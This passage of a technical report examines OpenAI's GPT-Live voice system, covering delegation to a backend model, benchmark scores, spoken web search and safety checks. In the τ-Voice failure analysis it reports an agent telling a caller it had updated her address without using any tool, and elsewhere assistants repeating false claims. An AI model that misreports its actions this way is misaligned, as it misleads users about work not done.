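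|---|---|---|
| One action | 85.7% / 0.67 s | 89.3% / 2.33 s |
| Several actions | 75.0% / 0.68 s | 89.3% / 4.71 s |
| Unrelated request while the assistant talks | 96.0% / 0.57 s | 95.3% / 1.27 s |

DuplexSLA made its calls after 0.64 seconds on average, compared with 2.77 seconds for the other system. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it matches the other system's accuracy, but it does so only on the last type of request. On requests with several actions, its accuracy was 14 percentage points lower.

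This test measures the delay up to the moment the model calls the tool, before any result arrives. That suits the 50 car and smart-home functions the model was built on, because turning up the air conditioning needs no spoken answer, but someone asking about trains would still have to wait for the search.

Difficult reasoning would be slow on this design. At ten tokens every 160 milliseconds, or about 63 a second, a 1,000-token plan would take 16 seconds. Zhang and colleagues set that limit to suit current hardware, and faster chips would raise it. GPT-Live's backend has no such limit because it doesn't have to keep pace with the audio. It can also be much larger than a model that has to produce speech several times a second.

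Some other systems start working while the user is still speaking. Lin and colleagues describe SHANKS, which reasons silently as the user talks and can call tools before the user finishes. A related system, StreamRAG, predicts search queries from speech as it arrives. Lin and colleagues caution that both were trained on synthetic data and that neither is publicly available, so outsiders haven't verified how they perform in real conversations. Chronological thinking, another method that Zhang and colleagues cite, spreads the reasoning over the same short time steps as the audio.

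All these methods save the most time when the important details come early in the sentence. If a user names the destination only in the last second, a search that depends on it can start at most one second before they finish speaking.

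## Whether handing over makes the answers better

Before GPT-Live, voice assistants did much worse than text models at the same work. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, March 2026) tested AI models on customer-service requests, both in writing and over a simulated phone line. The text model GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks. Three voice models completed between 31% and 51% in clean audio, and between 26% and 38% when callers had varied accents, noisy surroundings and a tendency to interrupt. If GPT-Live can pass the hard parts of a call to a strong text model, it should close some of that gap.

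### How τ-Voice tests a voice agent

The test has 278 tasks: 114 for a shop, 50 for an airline and 114 for a phone company. In one of them, a caller wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct her address. GPT-4.1 writes the caller's lines, and a speech generator turns them into audio. The agent gets the company's rules and a set of tools for reading and changing its records.

After the call, the test software compares the records with the correct result, and a language model checks that the agent told the caller what she needed to know. If the order contains the wrong puzzle, the agent fails, however friendly the conversation was. The main score is pass@1, the share of tasks completed at the first attempt. Sierra, which developed the test and sells customer-service agents, says in its article *𝜏-voice* that text agents face the same tasks, rules and tools.

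The caller and the agent exchange sound every 200 milliseconds, so either can talk over the other. In the clean version, callers have American accents and never interrupt. The realistic version of the jigsaw call lasts three minutes and has street noise, gaps in the sound and eight interruptions by the caller. At one point she says "Give me a moment" to someone nearby, and Google's Gemini Live stops mid-sentence to tell her to take her time.

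### Where the gap comes from

OpenAI's entry in the test was gpt-realtime-1.5, a single voice model that worked out its answers without handing questions to another model. The table compares it with two text models: GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't.

| Type of task | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | OpenAI voice, clean | OpenAI voice, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
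| Shop | 81% | 76% | 71% | 45% |
| Airline | 83% | 53% | 48% | 40% |
| Phone company | 90% | 34% | 28% | 21% |
| All | 85% | 54% | 49% | 35% |

In clean audio, the voice model scored five or six percentage points below GPT-4.1 on every type of task. Overall, it scored 36 points below GPT-5. GPT-4.1 scored 31 points below GPT-5 while working only in text, so most of the voice model's gap with GPT-5 seems to come from weaker reasoning. A reasoning backend should help most with the phone company's tasks, where GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are 56 points apart, and least with the shop's, where they are five points apart.

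The other voice models fit this pattern less closely. xAI's model scored 58% on the phone company's tasks in clean audio, far above GPT-4.1, but only 48% on the shop's tasks, far below GPT-4.1.

Under realistic conditions, OpenAI's model scored another 14 points lower overall and 26 lower on the shop's tasks. Ray and colleagues also added each difficulty to the shop calls separately. Noise lowered the score by 4 points, accents by 11, and interruptions and other turn-taking problems by 14. With accents, xAI's model scored 18 points lower and Google's only one point lower, though generated voices may not represent real accents well. A better backend can't do much about these losses if it receives the wrong words.

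Two people then examined 91 failed calls to find the first serious error in each. They chose tasks that models had been able to do in writing or in clean audio, so none of the tasks was simply too hard. They blamed the simulated caller for 14 failures and the agent for the other 77:

| Agent's first serious error | Calls | Would a stronger backend help? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 29 | Yes, if it receives the right request |
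| Misheard words | 26 | Only if it notices a problem and has the agent ask again |
| Invented facts or actions | 12 | Only if the voice model hands the work over |
| No response | 5 | Probably not |
| No solution within ten minutes | 5 | Possibly |

The last column is an inference, since none of the tested agents had a separate backend. It suggests that delegation could fix the largest group of errors but leave many of the others.

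Names and email addresses caused the most trouble. Agents got them wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter, and then couldn't open the account or do anything else. One agent told a caller "I've updated your shipping address" without using any tool.

GPT-Live-1.1 may do better here. 凤凰网's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026) reports that it handles letters and digits more reliably and follows instructions better. Following instructions better could also help it keep to a developer's delegation policy. The article gives no error rates for either version.

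### OpenAI's own results

OpenAI compared GPT-Live-1 with Advanced Voice Mode in July 2026, and with its developer model GPT-Realtime-2.1 in September. The backend differed between tests:

| Test | GPT-Live-1 | Earlier voice model | GPT-Live-1's backend and reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (expert science questions) | 84.2% | 45.3% | GPT-5.5 Thinking, high |
| BrowseComp (hard web research) | 75.2% | 0.7% | GPT-5.5 Thinking, high |
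| Spoken customer service | 86.2% | 45.7% | GPT-6 Astra, medium |
| Spoken banking support | 32.0% | 12.4% | GPT-6 Astra, medium |
| Full-Duplex-Bench v3 (hesitant requests) | 87.0% | 60.0% | Terra, low |

GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. Advanced Voice Mode scored only 20 points above that. BrowseComp questions require facts that usually take many searches to find. Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.7% on them, so GPT-Live gained an ability that ChatGPT's voice mode had practically lacked.

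*One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* concludes that the biggest July gains were on tasks that GPT-Live passed to GPT-5.5. It also points out that OpenAI compared GPT-Live only with its predecessor. OpenAI reported a gain on phone-company support tasks too, but it used an internal version of τ-Voice with a customized simulated caller, so the results can't be compared with public scores.

The September customer-service test covers the same three kinds of business as τ-Voice and weights them equally in the overall score. The banking test has 97 tasks that require the assistant to find information in the bank's documents and use account tools. GPT-Live-1 scored 32.0%, which corresponds to 31 tasks, against 12 for GPT-Realtime-2.1. Despite this large improvement, GPT-Live still failed about two thirds of the tasks, even with help from one of OpenAI's strongest models. Astra's score on the same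 tasks in writing would show whether they were too hard for it or whether holding a spoken conversation lowered the score, but OpenAI lists only voice systems in this comparison.

GPT-Live's score on Full-Duplex-Bench v3 also indicates how often it delegates. To pass, a system has to make the right tool calls. If only the backend could make them, as in OpenAI's usual design, GPT-Live must have handed over at least 87.0% of the requests, far more than Chen and colleagues' open voice model handed over on the same benchmark. The true figure is probably higher, because the backend, a mid-range model at low reasoning effort, must have made some mistakes.

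### Separating delegation from a better model

In all these comparisons, the systems differed in several ways. Advanced Voice Mode dates from 2024 and GPT-5.5 from 2026, so GPT-Live would probably have done better on science questions regardless of how OpenAI connected the two models. The voice model was also new, and it may have heard requests more accurately or interrupted less. OpenAI's results show that the whole system improved, but not how much delegation contributed.

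To find out, a tester could keep the tasks and tools the same and compare GPT-Live with several alternatives:

| Compare GPT-Live and its backend with | To find out |
|---|---|
| GPT-Live without a backend | How much delegation adds to the voice model's own answers |
| The same backend in a cascaded system | Whether the two-model design gives better answers than the older chain |
| The same backend working from typed requests | How much accuracy the system loses by using speech |
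| A single voice model that reasons as well as the backend | Whether a separate backend is necessary |

The comparison with a cascaded system is the most useful for judging OpenAI's design because it keeps the text model the same. OpenAI could have made this comparison in July, when the cascaded Standard mode and GPT-Live-1 on Instant both used GPT-5.5 Instant. It published sample conversations with both but no accuracy scores for Standard.

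Outside researchers haven't filled the gap either. Popoca Moran and colleagues' comparison with two cascaded systems covered only speed. Ray and colleagues suggested adding cascaded systems to τ-Voice, whose software already supports them, but Sierra still lists that comparison as unpublished.

SALMONN-duo was tested with and without a backend, and its gain on general-knowledge questions clearly came from the backend. But Duopra gained little from handing simple tool calls to a small backend, so handing over helps only when the backend can do something the voice model can't.

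Some evidence also suggests that a voice model can catch up with text models by doing its own reasoning. Sierra reports that the best τ-Voice score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. The last 29 points came in about two months, when xAI added reasoning to a model that takes in and produces speech directly. That model reached roughly 79% of the best text score. If Sierra's description is right, much of the gap between voice and text closed before GPT-Live launched, without a hand-over to a second model.

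### Independent tests

The testing firm Artificial Analysis has run GPT-Live-1 with two backends. The results below are from the December 2026 version of its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. Big Bench Audio consists of spoken reasoning questions. The last column comes from the firm's Speech Agent Arena, which also collects people's preferences between voice agents.

| System | τ-Voice | Big Bench Audio | Task success in the Arena |
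|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra, medium effort | 74.5% | 90.1% | 88.3% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol, low effort | 59.3% | 89.0% | 90.2% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1, high effort | 45.7% | 95.8% | 91.2% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1, minimal effort | 38.0% | 86.8% | 87.6% |

The τ-Voice column has the best public evidence that GPT-Live's backend matters. Replacing Sol at low effort with Astra at medium effort, while keeping the same voice model, raised the score by 15.2 points. Both the backend model and its reasoning effort changed, so we can't tell which mattered more. Higher effort raised the score of GPT-Realtime-2.1, a single model, by only 7.7 points.

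Both GPT-Live scores are uncertain because they came from a single trial, as Artificial Analysis noted in November, and they haven't changed since. Artificial Analysis normally averages three trials, according to the Chinese version of its leaderboard, *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*. If the trial included all 278 tasks, chance alone could move each score by five or six points in either direction. The 15-point difference between backends is too large to be due to chance, but GPT-Live's lead over xAI's Grok Voice 3.0, at 74.5% to 71.6%, could easily be. Riley (2026), in *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google*, rightly calls that lead narrow.

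Artificial Analysis also tested GPT-Live slightly differently from other models. It used Sierra's default settings for GPT-Live, which include extra instructions to hand reasoning and tool calls to the backend. Other models got only the shared instructions. This is reasonable, since a developer would write similar instructions for a real service, but the score doesn't show how well GPT-Live delegates without those instructions.

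The simulated caller worked differently too. In the original τ-Voice, the software can pause a call while the caller's language model decides what to say. GPT-Live needs a continuous stream of sound, so its caller has to respond in real time. That could make the caller less careful, and it's hard to tell whether this helped or hurt GPT-Live.

OpenAI reported a score of 86.2% for GPT-Live-1 with Astra at medium effort, almost 12 points above the independent score. For GPT-Realtime-2.1, OpenAI's previous voice model, both sources give 45.7%. The gap in the GPT-Live-1 scores might come from the caller, the instructions or chance in a single trial. Even with the lower score, GPT-Live-1 beat GPT-Realtime-2.1 by 29 points.

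By December, GPT-Live no longer had the highest score. Phonic 1.1 completed 82.8% of the tasks and Google's Gemini 4 Live 75.0%. Artificial Analysis classes all three as native audio models, even though GPT-Live hands work to a second model, so the label can't be used to tell whether the other two do the same.

On Big Bench Audio, GPT-Live with Astra scored 5.7 points below GPT-Realtime-2.1 at high effort. GPT-Live scored 90.1% with Astra and 89.0% with Sol, so changing the backend made almost no difference. The most likely explanation is that the voice model answered many of these questions itself. The note about extra hand-over instructions applies only to τ-Voice, and a short logic puzzle may seem easy enough to answer directly. GPT-Live might instead have handed the questions over but misheard or misreported something. Artificial Analysis doesn't publish how often GPT-Live handed questions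 over.

GPT-Live had no advantage in the Arena's success rates either. All four systems scored between 87.6% and 91.2%, and GPT-Live did slightly better with the weaker backend. Perhaps most of the tasks were easy enough for any of these models.

An overall ranking hides this variation. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* weights reasoning, customer-service tasks, listener preference and task success equally in a combined index. GPT-Live with Astra scores 83.3, compared with 73.4 for GPT-Realtime-2.1 at high effort. About seven points of that lead come from τ-Voice, while the reasoning and task-success scores reduce it.

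Riley reports that GPT-Live-1 cost less to run than GPT-Realtime-2.1, at about 3 cents per Big Bench Audio task compared with 5.5 cents. The difference in cost would change for tasks that need long reasoning from Astra.

### Four places to lose the answer

For a question that needs the backend, the user gets a correct answer only if four things go right. The voice model has to hand the question over, the request has to reach the backend intact, the backend has to get it right, and the voice model has to report the result faithfully. The chance of a correct answer is the product:

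chance of a correct answer = handed over × request intact × backend right × spoken faithfully

Each number is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier ones did. Suppose GPT-Live hands over 95% of the questions that need it, 95% of those requests arrive intact, the backend answers 90% of them correctly, and GPT-Live reports 97% of the correct answers faithfully. These figures are made up, but they give:

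0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.97 ≈ 0.79

The user gets a correct answer 79% of the time, but would get one 90% of the time by typing the same questions directly to the backend. Speech therefore lowers accuracy by 11 percentage points, even though every step looks reliable on its own.

A perfect backend would raise the result only to 88%, because the other three steps would still lose some answers. If GPT-Live handed over 60% of the questions, the result would fall to 50%. The hand-off ceiling is the result if every other step worked perfectly.

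Long calls are harder. If a caller needs three pieces of work and each has a 79% chance of success, all three succeed only 49% of the time. This may partly explain why voice agents do worse on customer service than on single questions. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they often aren't. A caller with a strong accent or a bad line may have trouble throughout the call.

Callers can correct some mistakes, such as a wrong date that GPT-Live reads back to them. An error in the answer itself is harder to catch, because callers usually ask questions they don't know the answer to.

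The published scores don't give the four numbers separately. τ-Voice mostly checks the final records, so a failed task could have gone wrong at any step. It also tests the last step only in part, because the simulated caller reads a transcript of what the agent said instead of listening to it, so a badly pronounced number wouldn't confuse the caller. Ray and colleagues think this matters little, since the people who reviewed the 91 failed calls could understand the agent in all of them.

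τ-Voice is also generous to systems that take time to think. Its simulated caller is more patient than a real one, and its tools answer instantly. A real caller might hang up during a wait that does no harm to the score.

### Questions the voice model keeps

When GPT-Live answers a question itself, the backend contributes nothing, however good it is. For a mixture of questions, the overall accuracy is:

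accuracy = share handed over × accuracy after a hand-over + share kept × voice model's own accuracy

Suppose GPT-Live hands over 40% of the questions in a conversation. Using the figures above for the last three steps, it answers 83% of those correctly. If it gets 80% of the others right on its own, its overall accuracy is:

0.40 × 0.83 + 0.60 × 0.80 ≈ 0.81

If OpenAI installed a backend that is right 99% of the time instead of 90%, overall accuracy would rise by only about three points, to 84%. Raising the accuracy of the voice model's own answers from 80% to 90% would add six points. This would explain why changing the backend had such a small effect on Big Bench Audio and such a large one on τ-Voice, where almost every task needs tools.

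Handing over an easy question can make the answer worse, because the risk of garbling the request or the result can outweigh the benefit of a stronger model. In this example, delegation gives the right answer 83% of the time, so GPT-Live should keep any question it has a better than 83% chance of answering correctly.

GPQA and BrowseComp are poor guides to everyday conversation because they consist of hard questions, the kind GPT-Live is meant to hand over. If someone mostly asks for recipe ideas and spelling, GPT-Live may rarely consult the backend, and the 39-point gain on GPQA is weak evidence about the answers she will get.

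### Testing each step

To improve a voice agent, a developer needs to know which of the four steps is failing. OpenAI's guide to testing voice agents describes three kinds of test, called Crawl, Walk and Run. Crawl plays the agent a single request in a generated voice. Walk plays it a single recorded request, preferably from a real person, and can add noise or gaps in the sound. Run gives the agent a whole conversation with a simulated caller.

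The guide's measurements correspond roughly to the four steps:

| Step | What to check | Example from the restaurant assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Handed over | Whether the agent delegated when it had to and refrained when it mustn't | It answers a question about closing time from the information it has |
| Request intact | Whether the details of the tool call match what the caller meant | It books 6 August after the caller corrects herself |
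| Backend right | Which tools ran, and what the records contain afterwards | It checks for a free table without booking one when the caller asks only about availability |
| Spoken faithfully | Whether the spoken answer matches the verified result | It confirms the booking only after the booking has succeeded |

Walk is useful for finding requests that fail because of poor audio. The developer plays the same booking request once from a clean recording and once with noise over the date. If only the noisy call fails, the backend probably isn't the cause. Crawl can test whether the agent uses earlier context. The developer supplies the start of a conversation as text and plays only the last sentence, "Please make it 7 p.m." The agent then has to recover the name, the date and the number of guests from the text.

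When a call fails, OpenAI advises developers to trace the request from the caller's audio to the final reply. If the transcript is right but the backend called a tool with the wrong date, the developer should look at the hand-over. If the booking went through but the caller never heard about it, the problem is in how the result came back.

The guide also recommends changing one thing at a time, such as the instructions, the backend or the sound quality. With the same recordings and tools, a developer could replace Luna with Astra and see whether completed bookings increase. If they don't, the voice model is probably losing the requests before they reach the backend, or the task is easy enough for Luna. OpenAI's published comparisons with its older voice models can't be used to diagnose problems in this way.

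Such tests have their own weaknesses. In Run, the simulated caller is another copy of GPT-Live, backed by a small Luna model. Two copies of the same voice model may understand each other better than either would understand a person on a bad line, which is one reason to use human recordings as well. The scoring can also be wrong. In OpenAI's sample restaurant call, the agent appeared to miss one reply in four because the software counted the caller's goodbye as two requests. Because a voice model can behave differently each time it hears the same recording, OpenAI tells developers to run important tests several times and report how often the agent succeeds.

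## Web search in a spoken conversation

ChatGPT's voice mode could search the web well before July 2026, so Search Engine Journal's headline *OpenAI GPT-Live Brings Search Into ChatGPT Voice* slightly overstates the change. With GPT-Live, a stronger model does the searching, and the user can keep talking while it searches.

### Search before GPT-Live

Advanced Voice Mode had no web access when it came out in 2024. In Beebom's *I Tried Out ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode*, the reviewer asked about OpenAI's recent decision to become a for-profit company. The model had no information about it because its training data ended in October 2023. Google's Gemini Live and ChatGPT's older voice mode could already look up recent events. In the OpenAI forum thread *New ChatGPT Advanced Voice feels like a downgrade*, a user got back to the older mode by typing a request that needed a search before he started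 talking.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT search for text in October 2024 and added it to Advanced Voice Mode that December, VentureBeat reported. In November 2025, it moved voice into the ordinary chat window, where each spoken answer also appeared as text, along with images, maps and weather. A user who asked for the day's news heard a summary and saw links to the stories, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new voice integration feels like the missing piece in AI chat*. In January 2026, OpenAI made spoken search answers more complete and improved shopping results. In February, it made voice better at using web search for free users.

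Searching couldn't fully make up for the model's outdated knowledge. When Willison (2026) asked for its knowledge cutoff in April 2026, the answer was April 2024. The model might fail to search when it needed to, or leave out the names that would make a good query. That may be part of why it did so badly on BrowseComp.

### How a spoken search works now

For GPT-Live to search the web, the voice model has to hand the question to the backend, and the backend has to choose to search instead of answering from memory. In the sample session in OpenAI's *Connect a server to GPT-Live*, the developer tells the voice model to delegate any request that needs current information. The backend, GPT-5.6 Luna, then decides whether to search.

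To search the web, the model first has to turn the question into search queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might start with "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", read the results and then try "CHS-114 conference 2025". It can also use the user's approximate location and saved memories, so if a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, it may search for vegan ones in that city. OpenAI describes this for ChatGPT search in general, and voice probably works the same way.

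Rewriting queries matters more in speech, because people don't talk in keywords. *ChatGPT Voice Just Made Search Feel Less Like Search*, an article by the search-marketing agency TechWyse, gives the example of someone with a plumbing problem who mentions that they live in North York. They ask whether it can wait until morning, what to check before calling someone, and which signs point to the sewer line. The last question is a poor query by itself, so the backend needs the earlier ones too.

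Context can also lead to wrong search results. OpenAI says ChatGPT Voice works out "today" and "tomorrow" from the time zone of the user's device or browser. If a traveller's phone is still set to the time zone she left, a question about tomorrow's trains could bring back the wrong day's timetable. OpenAI suggests including the exact date in such questions.

For some topics, ChatGPT shows a visual card while GPT-Live talks. OpenAI's examples are weather, stocks and sports, where answers often contain more numbers than people want to hear. GPT-Live can say that Saturday looks best for the beach while the card shows the hourly temperatures. Since the end of August, iPhones have also been able to show content from a voice conversation on the lock screen. Voice still lacks some text search features, such as finding an available table at a restaurant.

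### From a page of links to two sentences

Someone reading a page of search results can compare them, seeing who published each one, often when, and whether any two disagree. Reading ten results aloud, at 40 words each and 150 words a minute, would take 2 minutes and 40 seconds, so a voice assistant has to choose among them for the listener.

Suppose a museum's website gives one reopening date and an old news story gives another. Someone looking at the search results sees both dates and will probably trust the museum, but someone listening hears one date and learns of the disagreement only if the backend includes it in its answer and the voice model repeats it. OpenAI recommends short backend answers, which make for better conversation but can easily leave out a disagreement between sources. The voice model may also change a detail when it paraphrases the result.

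The listener can ask "Who says so?", which is easier than hunting through links. But if the backend's text didn't name the museum's website, the voice model would have to delegate again to find the source or give an unsupported answer.

### Where the sources go

In the developer version, citations reach the developer's application as separate data while the backend works. The application has to collect them as they arrive, because the backend's final message doesn't include them, and can then show them as links. A phone caller doesn't see those links, so she learns the source only if GPT-Live names it. A developer could tell the backend to include the publisher and date in its answer, or have the application text the links to the caller.

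Written answers in ChatGPT can include links, and a Sources button opens a list of the cited pages. GPT-Live's words appear in the chat as it speaks, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether links appear with them. Search Engine Journal raised the question on launch day, and OpenAI's help page on voice still had no answer in late November 2026. The previous voice mode showed links to news stories in the same chat window, so GPT-Live probably does too, at least for some searches.

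What the user can check depends on where she is:

| Situation | What she has |
|---|---|
| Looking at the phone during the conversation | The spoken answer, its text, sometimes a card and probably links |
| Driving, or walking with the phone in a pocket | The spoken answer |
| Back in the chat afterwards | A transcript, probably with any links |

Listening without looking is a large part of the appeal. Willison had his longest conversation with GPT-Live, a full hour, while walking his dog.

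The transcript isn't reliable for checking exact details afterwards. OpenAI warns that it may not match what either side said, especially if they talked over each other or there was noise. If GPT-Live says "9:52" and the transcript has "9:42", the user may think she misheard. OpenAI stores the audio with the transcript for 30 days, but its help page doesn't mention a way to play it back.

OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong, and tells users to open the linked page and check that it supports the answer.

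### A question with an out-of-date premise

Suppose a subscriber to ChatGPT's low-cost Go plan is out for a walk in early December 2026. She asks, "Now that Go includes GPT-Live-1, how long can I talk to it each day?" Go did include GPT-Live-1 at launch, but subscribers now get three hours of GPT-Live-1.1 Quip in any 24-hour period.

The change is probably too recent for the voice model to know about, so it delegates, and the backend searches for something like "ChatGPT Go GPT-Live limit". The results could include a news story from 8 July that gives Go subscribers GPT-Live-1, the September release note that takes it away, and the current help page. The backend has to notice the dates and prefer the newest page. GPT-Live might then give any of these answers:

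| Spoken answer | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "Three hours a day with GPT-Live-1." | The limit is right, but the model is out of date |
| "Three hours a day." | Nothing it states is wrong, but it leaves her mistake uncorrected |
| "Three hours in any 24, but with Quip, a smaller model. Go lost GPT-Live-1 in September." | Nothing |

All three answers sound equally sure. The second is the hardest to catch because it answers exactly what she asked and seems to confirm the rest. It gives her no reason to check, but if she looks up the limit on OpenAI's help page when she gets home, she might spot her mistake, because the same line names the model.

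She would do better to test the premise by asking, "Does Go still include GPT-Live-1?" An answer that ignored the change would then be plainly wrong, and she would know what to check.

### How accurate assistants are about the news

Sometimes the assistant has the outdated premise. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about the capture, and ChatGPT denied it had happened. Two days after the raid, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism typed the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The Tow Center argues in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) that old training data can't explain the difference, since OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The more likely cause is that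 ChatGPT didn't search the first time.

GPT-Live could make the same mistake if its voice model answers without delegating or if the backend doesn't search. The Tow Center also worries about the tone of such denials. Wired received an answer from Perplexity, another AI search service, saying that claims of Maduro's capture probably came from misinformation. Someone who hears that on a walk has no headlines in view to contradict it.

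Most other tests of assistants on current events also used text. In March 2025, the Tow Center tested how well eight AI search tools could cite news articles. Fortune (2025) reported that the tools answered incorrectly more than 60% of the time and rarely indicated uncertainty. The test measured how well they identified sources, not how accurate their ordinary answers were. It suggests that a listener who asks where an answer came from may be given the wrong source.

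Searching the web more often can give a model newer information, but it can also lead the model to repeat new false claims. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested ten AI tools in 2025 and found that web access had made them more useful on some prompts but had also led them to spread dangerous falsehoods. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) also attributes the problem partly to the tools becoming less likely to decline a question.

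*Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* looks at how searches go wrong. On each of 14 days in February 2026, researchers gave six models with web search 150 multiple-choice questions based on BBC reports, spread across six languages. The models were more likely to answer incorrectly when they retrieved a document that lacked the necessary facts. The paper also notes that each question began by giving the date, which few people do when they talk.

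In a later study, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions, presumably in writing. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI rated 90% of the election answers as failures, but it also counted bias and poor choice of sources, so an answer could fail even if every fact was correct.

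NewsGuard did test voice. In February 2026, it tried 20 false claims about health, politics and world news on three voice assistants. It put each claim to them as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request for a radio script that presented it as fact. The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* gives the share of claims that each assistant repeated:

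| Type of prompt | ChatGPT Voice | Gemini Live | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Leading question | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Request for a radio script | 50% | 45% | 0% |

NewsGuard's own article (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026, in *Risky AI*) reverses The Decoder's two figures for radio scripts. The figures differ by a single claim, and The Decoder's version fits the overall rates of 22% for ChatGPT and 23% for Gemini.

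Ten of ChatGPT's 13 failures came from radio scripts, where the user wanted a falsehood. The first two rows matter more for someone who wants to know the facts. In those rows, ChatGPT repeated one of 20 false claims when asked neutrally and two of 20 when the question assumed the claim was true. These numbers are too small to show a difference between ChatGPT and Gemini, but they suggest that a false premise in the question makes a false answer more likely.

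Amazon attributes Alexa+'s perfect result to its use of trusted news sources such as AP and Reuters, and NewsGuard draws a similar conclusion. They may be right, but the audit compared three finished products, so Alexa+ could also have done well because Amazon made it more likely to refuse.

NewsGuard ran this audit almost five months before GPT-Live launched, so the results are for the model that GPT-Live replaced. The text studies also used older models than the ones ChatGPT Voice now uses, so GPT-Live's error rate on the news may well be lower. NewsGuard scored only what the assistants said, so the results don't show whether people believe a spoken answer more readily than a written one.

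### What publishers stand to gain or lose

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT search, it told publishers that links in the answers and a sidebar of sources would help people discover their work (*Introducing ChatGPT search*, 2024). Vox Media's president, Pam Wasserstein, welcomed the promise of better credit for trustworthy news and a larger audience for publishers. Any website can become eligible to appear in the results by allowing OpenAI's search crawler to access it, though OpenAI doesn't guarantee a place.

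Search Engine Journal points out that GPT-Live gives ChatGPT another way to answer a question without the user visiting the source. Voice search can still send readers to a site only if the spoken answer names its sources or shows them on screen. TechWyse expects that many spoken answers will never lead to a click. Both publications write for people who make a living from web traffic, and neither gives figures on how much of that traffic voice search takes away.

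OpenAI hasn't said how many voice conversations involve a search. More than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, but that figure includes users of Dictation, which only turns speech into a typed message.

Some publishers have licensing deals in which OpenAI pays for access to their work, but they may still lose out. TechRadar's *ChatGPT search can't find the real news* describes an earlier test in which ChatGPT's text search credited quotations to the wrong source, even when the publisher was an OpenAI partner. When it couldn't reach the original article, it sometimes used a copy that another site had published without permission. TechRadar doubted that licence fees would make up for the lost traffic. A wrong credit is harder to discover in speech, because the listener has no link to click.

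OpenAI's case for voice search is mainly that users can get answers from its latest models while their hands are busy, and look at a card when they have a moment. Hands-free use also somewhat weakens the publishers' complaint, because someone who asks a question while driving wouldn't have opened a website at that moment. But a spoken answer does replace a visit when the user asks at a desk, or would otherwise have looked it up after arriving.

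### Google's spoken search

Google's closest equivalent to ChatGPT Voice is Gemini Live. After ChatGPT moved voice into the chat window in November 2025, TechRadar's reviewer found the two equally good to talk to but preferred ChatGPT because speech and text shared one conversation. Gemini Live opened on its own screen, with a button for the transcript, according to PhoneArena. According to Engadget's *Now you can use ChatGPT Voice without leaving your chat*, Gemini Live could also highlight objects in live video. GPT-Live still can't take video.

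In 2025, Google also launched Search Live, a voice mode in its search app that shows web links on the screen while it speaks. If listeners are looking at their phones, they can use the links to check the answer, and publishers have some chance of a visit.

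## Which model's safeguards apply

If a user asks ChatGPT how to get past the lock on a neighbour's back door, a refusal depends on the voice model's training when GPT-Live answers by itself, and mainly on the backend model's training when GPT-Live delegates the question. OpenAI says in its July 2026 system card that it trained the voice models to respond safely, using the same infrastructure as for its flagship models, and that delegated work reflects the safety training of the model that does it.

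The voice model still affects the safety of a delegated answer. When it rewords a reply about taking two medicines together, it could leave out the backend's warning about alcohol. A backend that receives only text also can't detect that the speaker sounds like a child or is crying.

### Checks during the conversation

OpenAI also checks what the user says and what GPT-Live produces during the conversation. If these checks detect something potentially unsafe, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message or show support resources as text. In higher-risk cases, it can end the conversation. When a user talks about self-harm, the support can include crisis helplines vetted by experts, according to OpenAI's launch announcement.

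A listener may hear the start of an unsafe reply before a check stops the rest. The system card gives no figures for how quickly the checks act, how much they miss or how often they cut off a harmless conversation.

OpenAI uses the same monitoring, review and enforcement for voice as for text. Parents can turn off voice for a teenager, and OpenAI may notify a parent with a linked account if there are signs of possible self-harm. GPT-Live speaks only in preset voices and has safeguards against imitating a real person.

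### The safety tests

OpenAI tested the voice models on two sets of prompts. One came from recordings of users who had agreed to share their conversations. For the other, OpenAI wrote difficult cases based on its safety policies and turned them into speech. Each cell in the table gives the score of the older Advanced Voice Mode model, followed by that of the GPT-Live model that replaced it:

| Category | Real prompts, GPT-Live-1 | Real prompts, mini | Synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts, mini |
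|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
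| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
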